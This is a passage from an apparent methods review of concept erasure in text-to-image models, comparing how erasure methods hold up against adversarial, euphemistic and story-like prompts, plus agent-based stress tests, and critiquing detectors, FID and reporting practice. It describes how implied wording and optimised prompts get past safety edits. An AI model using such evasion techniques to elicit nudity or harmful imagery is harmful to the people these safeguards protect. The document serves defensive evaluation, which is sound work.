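I2P is the most relevant of the five because, as Farashah and colleagues point out, nobody designed its prompts as attacks. Many of them contain no explicit words, but the usual score is a single percentage that combines them with prompts that name nudity. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates nudity for only about a third of the 931 prompts tagged "sexual", so the other 600 or so count as successes whether or not a method is applied.

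The adversarial sets have higher baselines but are less suited to testing implied meaning. Nguyen and Patel describe MMA's prompts as keeping their unsafe intent while evading prompt filters. But an optimiser produced the text, so a developer can't infer from a good score on MMA how a method handles a euphemism that a person would use. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have the same limitation. Ring-A-Bell's prompts may be too explicit, since the examples that Farashah and colleagues print name the concept outright.

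Baselines differ so much between sets that it helps to divide the ASR after erasure by the ASR before it:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} .$$

This is the surviving share. It is 0% if a method removed every failure and 100% if it removed none.

### Stories that avoid the word

Nguyen and Patel tested CGCE, their classifier-based correction, on 100 story-like prompts that evoke nudity without explicit words. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts, each about 60 words long. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs). EraseFlow is a fine-tuning method from 2025.

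| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 57% | 78% |
| SAFREE | 10% | 18% | 67% |
| EraseFlow | 0% | 13% | 15% |
| CGCE | 0% | 6% | 8% |

CGCE did very well, but its own developers commissioned the prompts and ran the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote some of CGCE's training pairs, so the stories may share phrasing with those pairs. EraseFlow did nearly as well. On FLUX, the two methods differ by seven images out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

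SAFREE's poor result on FLUX seems to come from the model rather than the implicit wording. Nguyen and Patel attribute it to the wording because SAFREE looks for single tokens close to a list of unsafe terms. But in their own results on FLUX, 86% of failures on the story prompts remained with SAFREE, compared with 90% on Ring-A-Bell and 98% on I2P. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 32% remained on the stories and 77% on Ring-A-Bell. SAFREE therefore handled the stories at least as well as it handled prompts that name nudity.

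The paper prints two of the 100 stories. In one, the philosopher Diogenes sits in his barrel, having given up even his clothes. In the other, someone helps a sick partner out of their pyjamas and into a bath. Neither contains an explicit word, but both state fairly literally that a person has undressed. If the other 98 are similar, the test covers long descriptions in which the situation implies nudity, but not figures of speech such as "birthday suit".

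The set also has no harmless stories for comparison. CGCE's classifier sometimes flags ordinary captions by mistake, and it might do so more often with innocent stories about baths or philosophers.

### Descriptions in place of names

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) built a much larger test with 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 company logos and the seven unsafe categories of I2P. They prompt the model with each concept's name, with compounds such as "cutecat", and with three kinds of indirect wording that ChatGPT wrote: synonyms or nicknames, one-sentence descriptions, and longer descriptions that avoid the name. The long prompt for "dog", for instance, begins with a loyal companion with a wagging tail. They generate 30 images per prompt, and a classifier for each domain checks whether the concept appears.

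Four native English speakers also tested whether people can understand the descriptions. They read 94 of them and picked the concept from five options, two of which were visually similar to the right one. They were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones. For the unsafe categories, the figures were 79% and 89%. Picking from five options is easier than naming the concept unaided, so the descriptions may be somewhat vaguer than these figures suggest.

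Wei and colleagues report raw rates of successful erasure alongside the unedited model's rates. The table shows their averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4, converted into surviving shares. CA is an early fine-tuning method.

| Method | Objects, name | Objects, synonym | Objects, long description | Unsafe, name | Unsafe, synonym | Unsafe, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 89% | 101% | 103% | 77% | 73% | 86% |
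| ESD | 11% | 30% | 50% | 37% | 45% | 74% |
| UCE | 18% | 34% | 34% | 71% | 97% | 85% |
| MACE | 1% | 16% | 38% | 35% | 73% | 88% |

MACE removed nearly every object that a prompt named, but it left more than a third of the objects that long prompts described without naming them. None of the four methods worked well on long descriptions of unsafe content. ESD, the most effective, removed only about a quarter of the unsafe images.

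The unsafe columns should be read with some caution. They average seven categories, so they provide little evidence about nudity in particular. Wei and colleagues also instructed ChatGPT to keep the long unsafe descriptions "indirect, subtle, and fully safe". Some of the images that the detectors flagged may therefore have been harmless, and an erasure method has no reason to change those. A steady rate of false alarms would raise every surviving share. This problem affects the object columns less, and they show the same trend.

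The celebrity results show why the baseline matters. Given long descriptions, the unedited model already failed to draw the right person 92.5% of the time, so MACE had almost nothing to erase, as Wei and colleagues point out. After erasure, the failure rate rose only to 97.6%. A test of metaphors could have the same problem, since any erasure method will appear to work perfectly if the image model doesn't understand the metaphor.

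EraseBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, also includes indirect wording, but according to Wei and colleagues it relies on synonyms of a few words, such as "physical combat" for "fight". They argue that synonyms miss failures that longer descriptions expose. Their results for objects support this for ESD and MACE, whose surviving shares rise by about 20 points from synonyms to long descriptions, but not for UCE, where both give the same result. Synonyms are still worth including, because a method that fails on "kitten" after erasing "cat" is unlikely to handle anything subtler.

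### Methods that depend on the name

MACE and ESD lost the most effectiveness in both domains when prompts implied the concept without naming it, as one would expect of methods that learn from prompts containing the name. UCE lost less on objects, partly because it removed fewer named objects to begin with. CA removed little even when prompts named the concept, so its effectiveness could not drop much.

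Neither test included TRCE or any of the retrained text encoders, so these methods, which have some of the best scores on adversarial prompts, have no published scores on the stories or the descriptions. There are signs that adversarial scores don't carry over to these prompts. MACE left only about 6% of the unedited model's failures on both MMA and Ring-A-Bell in Nguyen and Patel's tests, but 88% of those on long unsafe descriptions in Wei and colleagues' test. EraseFlow, by contrast, had an ASR of 29.5% on Ring-A-Bell with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on none of the stories. These comparisons are only suggestive because the tests use different judges and cover different content, but they are a reason for developers to test methods directly on implied prompts.

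### Agents that search for failures

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, object to fixed lists of prompts because a model can pass them and still fail under other conditions. Their system, STACE, uses several language-model agents. One draws on summaries of published research to propose a test of the edited model, another criticises the proposal, and a third turns it into code. The system then checks the images and uses the results to choose its next test.

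The paper reports ten tests of ten images each on ten concepts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with ESD. The agents' prompts produced the erased concept in 51.1% of images on average, compared with 12.6% for prompts that GPT-5 wrote directly, without this feedback. For nudity alone, the rates were 67% and 7%, while Ring-A-Bell reached 84%. The paper gives Ring-A-Bell's average over the ten concepts as 45.9%, but the ten individual results average 48.9%, so the agents' overall lead is about two points, not five.

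GPT-5's 7% suggests that a test set of implied prompts may miss most of a method's failures if a language model writes all the prompts in one attempt, as happened with the stories. GPT-5 may also have written unusually mild prompts. Running them on the unedited model would have shown whether it did.

A test succeeds if any image shows the concept, even if the prompt names it, so the 51.1% is not a failure rate for implied prompts. Xue and colleagues also compared erasure methods by the share of tests that exposed at least one failure. MACE had the lowest share, at 34%, compared with 57% for UCE. But tests whose code didn't run were counted as exposing no failure, and only 73% of the tests on MACE ran, while all of those on UCE did. Among tests that ran, the rates were roughly 47% and 57%, so MACE's advantage is smaller than it looks.

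### Language understanding as a risk

If a model interprets a euphemism literally, it doesn't generate the harmful content the euphemism implies. Models that process language better might therefore generate implied content more readily, and some evidence suggests that they do.

The first row of the table of stories gives the most direct evidence. The same 100 prompts produced nudity 31% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 57% on version 3 and 78% on FLUX. On I2P's "sexual" prompts, Nguyen and Patel reported rates between 32% and 39% for all three models. So FLUX is hardly more prone to nudity than Stable Diffusion 1.4 in general, but it is far more prone to it when a long story implies it. This may be because Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX both use T5. Or CLIP's 77 positions may simply cut off the ends of the longest stories.

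In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system. They switched off all external safeguards, generated ten images for each of 1,184 unsafe prompts, and used an automated moderation service to judge the images. The diffusion models produced fewer unsafe images on all five sets of prompts. On a set of long, detailed sentences, an average of 28% and 20% of their images were unsafe, compared with 30% to 61% for the multimodal models.

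Leng and colleagues attribute part of the gap to damaged images. Given 50 prompts with complicated wording from the message board 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures or pictures of text 80% of the time. None of the multimodal models did so more than 5% of the time. The moderation service rated 99.4% of the damaged images as safe, so these failures made the diffusion models appear safer. When Leng and colleagues replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still produced damaged images 75.5% of the time, so the sentence structure is probably the cause, not the unsafe content.

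This supports the idea that a model has to understand a prompt before it can draw something harmful from it. But many of the prompts were crude and explicit, and they tested difficult language more than implied meaning. Leng and colleagues include only one case study of a figurative prompt, a vulgar phrase for a filthy place. The two diffusion models drew the words literally, while the two multimodal models shown drew squalid surroundings. Leng and colleagues also translated the long sentences into Chinese. Both diffusion models then scored zero, and the highest average among the others was 24%. Although translating a prompt doesn't test implied meaning, this result also illustrates how a model can be safe because it doesn't understand the prompt.

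*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer generators on 669 requests for images that could help someone do harm, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. Three AI judges scored each image for how well it followed the prompt and how fully it realised the intended harm. Generators that scored higher on following prompts also tended to score higher on realising the harm (rank correlation 0.96 across the 11 generators).

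Human reviewers accepted a request only if it stated a clear harmful objective, so the benchmark doesn't test implied wording. When a prompt openly asks for something harmful, following it well and realising the harm are almost the same thing. Within individual images, the quality of the rendered text and data had the strongest link with realised harm, at 0.44, so drawing ability matters as well as understanding. The benchmark shows that more capable generators carry out harmful requests more fully, but not whether they are also better at recognising implied harm.

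### Building an implied test set

None of these tests has everything developers would want, but they can combine the better features of each. For a single concept, such as nudity, the procedure could be as follows.

1. **Collect prompts without a listed word.** The list should contain the concept's name, its synonyms, and every explicit term in the method's training pairs. The developer should label each prompt as a literal description, a euphemism, a metaphor, a reference to an artist or a harmful combination, because a single average would hide a failure on one kind. Sorting I2P with the same list is a cheap way to start, and it supplies wording from real users.

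2. **Check that people see the meaning.** Several readers who don't know the concept should say what they would expect the picture to show. An open question is stricter than Wei and colleagues' five options. The acceptance rule that Zhu and colleagues used for FVH-Bench, which requires at least four of five independent reviewers, would work here too. This step also removes optimised text that nobody can read.

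3. **Check that the unedited model draws it.** The developer should generate about ten images per prompt and keep the prompts that show the concept reasonably often. The baseline ASR should then come from fresh images with new random seeds. Reusing the first images would overstate it, because some prompts will have passed by luck. Each image model needs its own check, since a prompt that does nothing on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may work on FLUX.

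4. **Add harmless controls.** Some should use the same words innocently, such as "crimson poppies bloomed across the hillside" beside "crimson bloomed across his shirt". Others should be harmless figures of speech, such as "a blanket of snow over a sleeping village". A method that removes the blood but also the poppies has learned to avoid a word, and one that spoils the village may be reacting to figurative language in general.

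5. **Keep the set apart from the training pairs.** Removing identical prompts isn't enough. If "birthday suit" appears in training, every test prompt with that idiom should go, and so should any prompt built on a training template. A different person or language model should write the test prompts.

6. **Make the set large enough.** If a method fails on none of 100 prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 prompts the limit falls to about 1%. The same arithmetic applies to each kind of prompt separately, so 100 prompts split evenly over five kinds would leave a limit of about 14% for each.

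## Scoring what was erased and what was damaged

Results tables in erasure research typically have several columns of attack success rates (ASRs) and one or two of damage scores, all reported to two decimal places. Few of the numbers are that precise, and columns with the same heading often measure different things in different papers.

### How much one image matters

TRCE's two stages together scored 1.27% on Ring-A-Bell, which is one image in 79. A single failure is compatible with a wide range of true failure rates, and a 95% confidence interval gives that range. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small counts. Here it gives −1.2% to 3.7%, and a failure rate can't be negative. Wilson's interval is a better choice:

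$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96 .$$

With $\hat p = 1/79$ and $n = 79$, the interval runs from 0.2% to 6.8%. The table gives the interval for each of TRCE's five nudity scores.

| Test set | Failures | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P ("sexual") | 12 of 931 | 1.29% | 0.7% to 2.2% |
| MMA | 14 of 1,000 | 1.40% | 0.8% to 2.3% |
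| P4D | 3 of 150 | 2.00% | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 1 of 79 | 1.27% | 0.2% to 6.8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 1 of 142 | 0.70% | 0.1% to 3.9% |

The intervals matter most when two methods are close. RECE, the best of the earlier methods on Ring-A-Bell, failed on five of the 79 prompts, and TRCE failed on one. If the two methods were equally good, six failures would split 5–1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time, so Ring-A-Bell alone is weak evidence that TRCE is better. The difference is clear on MMA, where RECE failed on 231 prompts and TRCE on 14.

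Converting the percentages back into image counts also exposes mistakes. Chen and colleagues say that their P4D set has 151 prompts, but almost all their percentages for it correspond to whole numbers of images out of 150. Three of their Ring-A-Bell scores don't correspond to a whole number of images out of 79. One of these, 26.76% for TRCE's steering stage alone, matches 38 out of 142, the size of UnlearnDiffAtk, so it may belong in the next column. These discrepancies don't change the main result, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single cell.

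Chen and colleagues give the four adversarial sets equal weight in their mean even though the sets differ in size, so one extra failure on Ring-A-Bell raises the mean by 0.32 percentage points and one on MMA by 0.025. In their ablation of the steering strength $\beta$, the mean rose from 1.33% at the chosen setting to 2.32% at the next one up, and three or four extra failures in the small sets could account for that increase.

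Generating more images per prompt helps less than the image count suggests, because images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. EMMA, by Wei and colleagues, generates 30 images from each of five long descriptions per concept, which gives 150 images but only five ways of describing the concept. A confidence interval that treated the 150 images as independent would be much too narrow.

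Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for chance variation within one test set. The score can still be misleading if the test prompts differ from those that users write, or if the detector is wrong.

### The same method in two papers

Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 30.80% for UCE on MMA, while Farashah and colleagues report 75.50%. Chance can't explain a gap of 447 images in 1,000. They also report different ASRs for the unedited model (79.00% and 93.20%).

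| Setting | Chen and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Detector and threshold on MMA | NudeNet, 0.45 | NudeNet, 0.45 |
| Sampler and number of steps | DDIM, 30 steps | not given |
| Guidance scale | not given | not given |
| Random seeds on MMA | not given | not given |
| Body parts that count as nudity | "exposed", no list | no list |
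| Code for UCE | official version | not given |
| Words that UCE erased | not given | not given |

The threshold doesn't explain the gap on MMA, because both papers use 0.45 there. Farashah and colleagues use 0.6 for their other tests but lower it for MMA to match earlier work. The threshold doesn't explain the gap on Ring-A-Bell either. A higher threshold can only reduce the number of detections, yet Farashah and colleagues report 98.13% for the unedited model at 0.6, while the other paper reports 59.49% at 0.45. The two papers probably used different prompts, because Farashah and colleagues' percentages fit a set of 107 prompts rather than 79.

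Comparing surviving shares instead of ASRs should remove much of the difference between baselines. The table gives them for UCE and ESD.

| Test set | UCE, Chen and colleagues | UCE, Farashah and colleagues | ESD, Chen and colleagues | ESD, Farashah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 39% | 81% | 74% | 49% |
| P4D | 52% | 38% | 98% | 30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 23% | 22% | 85% | 27% |

The papers now agree about UCE on Ring-A-Bell but still rank ESD and UCE in opposite orders on MMA. A stricter detector or a different sampler would tend to shift both methods' scores in the same direction, so the researchers probably ran different versions of the methods. ESD does much better in one paper than in the other on all three sets. That would make sense if one paper used ESD-x and the other used ESD-u, the version meant for nudity, but neither specifies the version. UCE's result presumably depends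 on which words the researchers chose to erase.

TRCE's score from one paper therefore shouldn't be compared with TEA's from the other to decide which method is better. On MMA the scores are 1.40% and 1.20%, a difference of two images, but the two papers' results for UCE differ by several hundred images. Rankings within a paper are safer, though UCE and ESD rank in opposite order in the two papers, which shows that even these rankings depend on how carefully the researchers set up the competing methods.

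### What NudeNet counts

Researchers who use NudeNet have to choose which exposed body parts count as nudity and set a confidence threshold. Few papers list these choices, but *Beyond Text Prompts* does. It uses a threshold of 0.6 and counts nine classes, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies. Under that rule, an image of a barefoot woman in yoga clothes counts as a failed erasure. A method can therefore lower its ASR by drawing shoes, and a model that correctly draws a man in swimming trunks scores badly.

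Farashah and colleagues tested how much the choice of detector matters after noticing that their method, TEA, seemed to fail on nearly half of the Ring-A-Bell prompts with FLUX. They looked at images NudeNet had flagged and found clothed people, with detections on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. They then scored the same images with LlavaGuard, a model that rates a whole image as safe or unsafe under a list of categories, and counted an image only if LlavaGuard rated it unsafe for sexual content or nudity.

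| Test set | Model | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | FLUX, unedited | 67.90% | 11.50% |
| | FLUX with TEA | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | FLUX, unedited | 72.15% | 46.84% |
| | FLUX with TEA | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | FLUX, unedited | 58.68% | 20.66% |
| | FLUX with TEA | 13.22% | 0.83% |

On MMA, the surviving share is 18% with NudeNet as the judge and under 3% with LlavaGuard, so the choice of judge determines whether the method appears to leave a good deal or remove nearly everything.

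False alarms distort the score of an erased model more than that of an unedited one. Let $p$ be the true share of images with nudity, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other images that it flags by mistake. The measured rate $r$ and the true rate are then related by

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

If $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 10%, a measured 67.90% corresponds to a true rate of 68.1%. But a measured 12.20% corresponds to a true rate of only 2.6%, because most of it is false alarms, which would produce a score of 10% even if erasure were perfect.

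These values of $s$ and $f$ are invented, and false alarms may not fully explain why the detectors disagree. If 11.50% of the unedited model's MMA images show nudity, as LlavaGuard's results suggest, then NudeNet wrongly flags nearly two thirds of the rest. Its false-alarm rate can't be that high on TEA's images, because it flags only 12.20% of them. More likely, the unedited model draws many people who show a lot of skin without being explicit, and the two detectors differ on how much skin counts as nudity. NudeNet suits a developer who wants no bare skin, while something like LlavaGuard suits one who wants no explicit images.

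LlavaGuard could also miss real nudity, and Farashah and colleagues don't report how either detector compares with human judgement. The clothed examples they print are not a random sample. They also give LlavaGuard scores only for TEA and the unedited model, so TEA's lead over its main competitor, DES, might shrink or grow if LlavaGuard scored both. Having people label 100 or 200 randomly chosen images from each model would give rough values for $s$ and $f$ and settle most of these questions.

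### Q16 and the other categories

NudeNet can't detect violence or hate, so researchers usually score those categories with Q16. Chen and colleagues give scores for I2P's seven categories, but they categorize each image by its prompt's tag, not by what it shows. Their 21.2% for "hate" means that Q16 flagged that share of the images from prompts tagged "hate" as inappropriate, whether or not the images were hateful.

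Sexual content is the only category scored with both detectors. For the unedited model on I2P, Q16 flags 54.5% of the images and NudeNet 34.69%. Some of the difference may come from suggestive pictures without exposed body parts, and some may come from unrelated content, such as blood in a picture that was supposed to be erotic. These cases can't be distinguished from the two scores alone.

The paper's table of Q16 scores, partly copied from an earlier paper, probably contains a copying error. It lists an overall rate of 35.6% for the older method SLD, identical to the unedited model's. But six of SLD's seven categories lie between 16.0% and 22.9%, and the seventh is 41.1%, so an overall rate of 35.6% would require the seventh to contain at least 70% of the prompts. A reader who looked only at the "overall" column would conclude that SLD does nothing.

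Wei and colleagues combine NudeNet and Q16 to detect unsafe content, which covers more kinds of harm. But all these detectors judge only the image, so they will miss much of the harm that depends on who is targeted, as harassment often does.

### FID and the number of images

FID depends heavily on the number of images used to compute it. Farashah and colleagues report an FID for TEA of 13.96 with 5,000 images and 46.50 with 1,000, using the same method and settings. The CLIP score hardly changed (30.72 and 30.65).

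Part of the reason is visible in FID's first term, the squared distance between the means of two sets of feature vectors. Sample means are noisy, and squaring turns noise into a positive number. If the sets have true means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent images, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_2}{n_2}.$$

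The last two terms stay positive even if the edit changes nothing, and they grow fivefold when the sample shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000 images. The covariance term adds further error because 1,000 images are too few to estimate how the 2,048 numbers in the standard feature vector vary together.

FID therefore has a floor above zero, even for an edit that does no damage. Chen and colleagues compare 3,000 images from each edited model with a larger set from the original one. Their mildest edit, built from a single sentence template, has an FID of 10.57 and a CLIP score within 0.03 of the unedited model's, so the floor in their tables is probably near 10. MACE's FID of 17.44 is only 1.4 times TRCE's 12.08, but if the floor is 10, MACE is more than three times as far above it, which makes the damage easy to misjudge from the raw scores. This comparison is rough because FID isn't additive, but researchers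 could find the actual floor by scoring 3,000 new images from the unedited model in the same way.

FID also depends on the reference set. Wei and colleagues compare images from their own test prompts with real photographs from COCO. For celebrities, FID fell from 130.03 with the unedited model to 84.20 after ESD. Celebrity portraits look unlike typical COCO photographs, so the score may have fallen because the edited model replaced the celebrity with something more ordinary, rather than because ESD improved the model.

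### Damage close to the erased concept

Most damage scores come from COCO captions, which rarely mention anything close to the erased concept. A method that erases guns could also ruin cameras, which are shaped and held similarly, with little effect on a score averaged over kitchens, buses and giraffes.

*Beyond Text Prompts* directly measures whether erasing one concept damages others. After erasing "gun", it prompts the model for phones, cameras and umbrellas, and uses CLIP to check how often the requested object appears. It repeats the test with dolphins, whales and goldfish after erasing "tench", a freshwater fish. The paper's own method, TICoE, erases with reference images as well as text, as does the earlier Co-Erasing.

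| Method | CLIP score on COCO (gun erased) | Camera (gun erased) | Umbrella (gun erased) | Goldfish (tench erased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 92.54% | 96.30% | 98.15% |
| ESD | 0.302 | 68.25% | 92.59% | 75.93% |
| UCE | 0.312 | 87.30% | 94.44% | 59.62% |
| Co-Erasing | 0.304 | 39.68% | 55.56% | 48.15% |
| TICoE | 0.304 | 92.06% | 96.30% | 96.30% |

Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same CLIP score on COCO, but one still draws a recognisable camera 92% of the time and the other only 40%, so CLIP score can miss damage to neighbouring concepts. Testing only one neighbouring concept is not enough either, because UCE left cameras almost intact when it erased guns but seriously damaged goldfish when it erased tench.

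Judging by the percentages, each object was probably tested on about 50 to 60 images, so the smaller differences mean little. TICoE's lead over UCE on cameras, for example, is about three images. The test is also imperfect, because one of the five camera prompts printed in the supplement describes a fashion portrait with no camera.

A second experiment gave every method the same bank of prompts for the erased concept. The additional wordings of "gun" made UCE's erasure more complete, lowering its ASR from 8% to 2%, but they also cut its preservation score, apparently again for cameras, by more than half to 39.68%. TRCE's preservation score was 87.30%, second only to TICoE's. But adversarial prompts still made TRCE produce guns 32% of the time, and the people running the test had a competing method.

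Wei and colleagues ask the same question on a larger scale. For each erased concept, they test whether the edited model can still draw random other concepts and the five that ChatGPT named as most similar. The unedited model is again the baseline, so "kept" in the table is the edited model's score for similar concepts divided by the unedited model's.

| Method | Objects: random | Objects: similar | Objects: kept | Unsafe: random | Unsafe: similar | Unsafe: kept |
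|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.4% | 94.5% | – | 95.1% | 63.1% | – |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 79% | 92.2% | 48.0% | 76% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 91% | 93.0% | 61.9% | 98% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 84% | 95.3% | 57.0% | 90% |

For unsafe content, the random concepts are ordinary objects, while the similar ones are safe subjects that look like the unsafe category. ESD scores 92.2% on the random concepts and 48.0% on the similar ones, but the unedited model also scores only 63.1% on the similar ones. It is therefore fairer to attribute about 15 points of ESD's drop to the erasure, rather than all 44.

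UCE kept 98% of the safe lookalikes, but in the same benchmark it removed less than a third of the unsafe images requested by name. A method that barely edits the model will always score well on retention, so retention scores are informative only alongside an erasure score from the same model.

Erasure damages artistic styles more. After ESD erased one style, the model could produce similar styles only 20.0% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the unedited model. Farashah and colleagues found a starker case on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where SAFREE changed other artists' images more than those of its target, Van Gogh. The scores were 0.49 and 0.41 on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look.

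Wei and colleagues also test whether erasure changes who appears when a prompt refers only to "a person". They compare those images with images of men and of women, and a positive score means they look more like the images of men. After ESD erased objects, the score rose from 0.005 to 0.014. They conclude that ESD worsens both gender and ethnic bias, but the scores in their main table support this only for gender. ESD's two ethnicity scores are equal to or lower than the unedited model's in all five domains. Without intervals, it is hard to know whether shifts of a few thousandths are meaningful.

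### Pictures with nobody in them

A detector-based score can also look successful because the model has stopped drawing people. In tests on celebrities, an image without a face counts as "not recognised", just like an image of a stranger. Farashah and colleagues therefore counted how many of the images generated for the erased celebrities contained any face. They erased one, five or ten celebrities at a time and generated 250 images in each case.

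| Method | Images with a face |
|---|---|
| UCE | above 98% in every case |
| TEA | at least 96.8% in every case |
| SAFREE | 90.0% to 94.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% with one erased, 82.8% with five |
| DES | 75.2% with ten erased |
| ESD | 66.0% to 73.6% |

TEA's recognition rate is therefore under 1% almost entirely because its images show other people. Up to a third of ESD's images had no face. ESD may well have removed the celebrities too, but a user who asked for a portrait would not be satisfied with an empty room.

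The same check could work for nudity, with a person detector in place of the face detector. It would catch outcomes that improve the usual ASR, such as the fox that DES generated in response to an adversarial prompt. A stricter version would also check the setting.

### Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

Over-erasure is likeliest where harmless prompts share words or imagery with unsafe ones. Three kinds seem especially exposed:

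- **Figurative prompts**, such as "the naked truth, as a newspaper cartoon" or "a bleeding heart, the garden flower".
- **Medical prompts**, such as a leaflet on breast self-examination or a diagram of how to dress a wound.
- **Artistic prompts**, such as a student's sketch of Michelangelo's *David*.

None of the results above includes a separate score for any of them. EMMA's safe lookalikes come closest, but their score is an average over seven unsafe categories. *Beyond Text Prompts* shows pictures of yoga and showering that survive the erasure of nudity, which is encouraging, but a few chosen pictures don't show how often this happens. The tests on artists measure whether other styles survive the erasure of Van Gogh, not whether Renaissance painting survives the erasure of nudity.

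These prompts would probably be damaged. Mapping "nude" onto "wearing clothes" should affect images of *David* as much as any other nude, and even the more flexible methods are unlikely to preserve the statue's nudity unless the training data includes such prompts.

Scoring these prompts requires deciding what the edited model should produce, as well as measuring what it does produce. A flower should look the same before and after the edit, so any change counts as damage. *David* is nude, so NudeNet may well flag a faithful picture of him as a failed erasure. Whether it is a failure depends on what the developer wants the product to allow. Prompts like that belong in a separate set, with the intended outcome written down before the test. Otherwise the same picture could count as a failure in one column and a success in another.

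### A reporting checklist

1. Give the number of failures and the number of prompts for every ASR, with a 95% interval.
2. Give the unedited model's ASR on the same prompts, with the same seeds.
3. State the image model, sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and images per prompt.
4. Name the version of each competing method and the words that it erased.
5. Name the detector, its threshold and the classes that count, and have people label a random sample of its verdicts.
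6. Give the number of images behind each FID, the reference set, and the unedited model's score under the same procedure.
7. Test several concepts close to the erased one, and report the unedited model's score on each.
8. Count how many of the "safe" images still show the person and setting that the prompt asked for.
9. Report harmless figurative, medical and artistic prompts separately, with the intended outcome for each.
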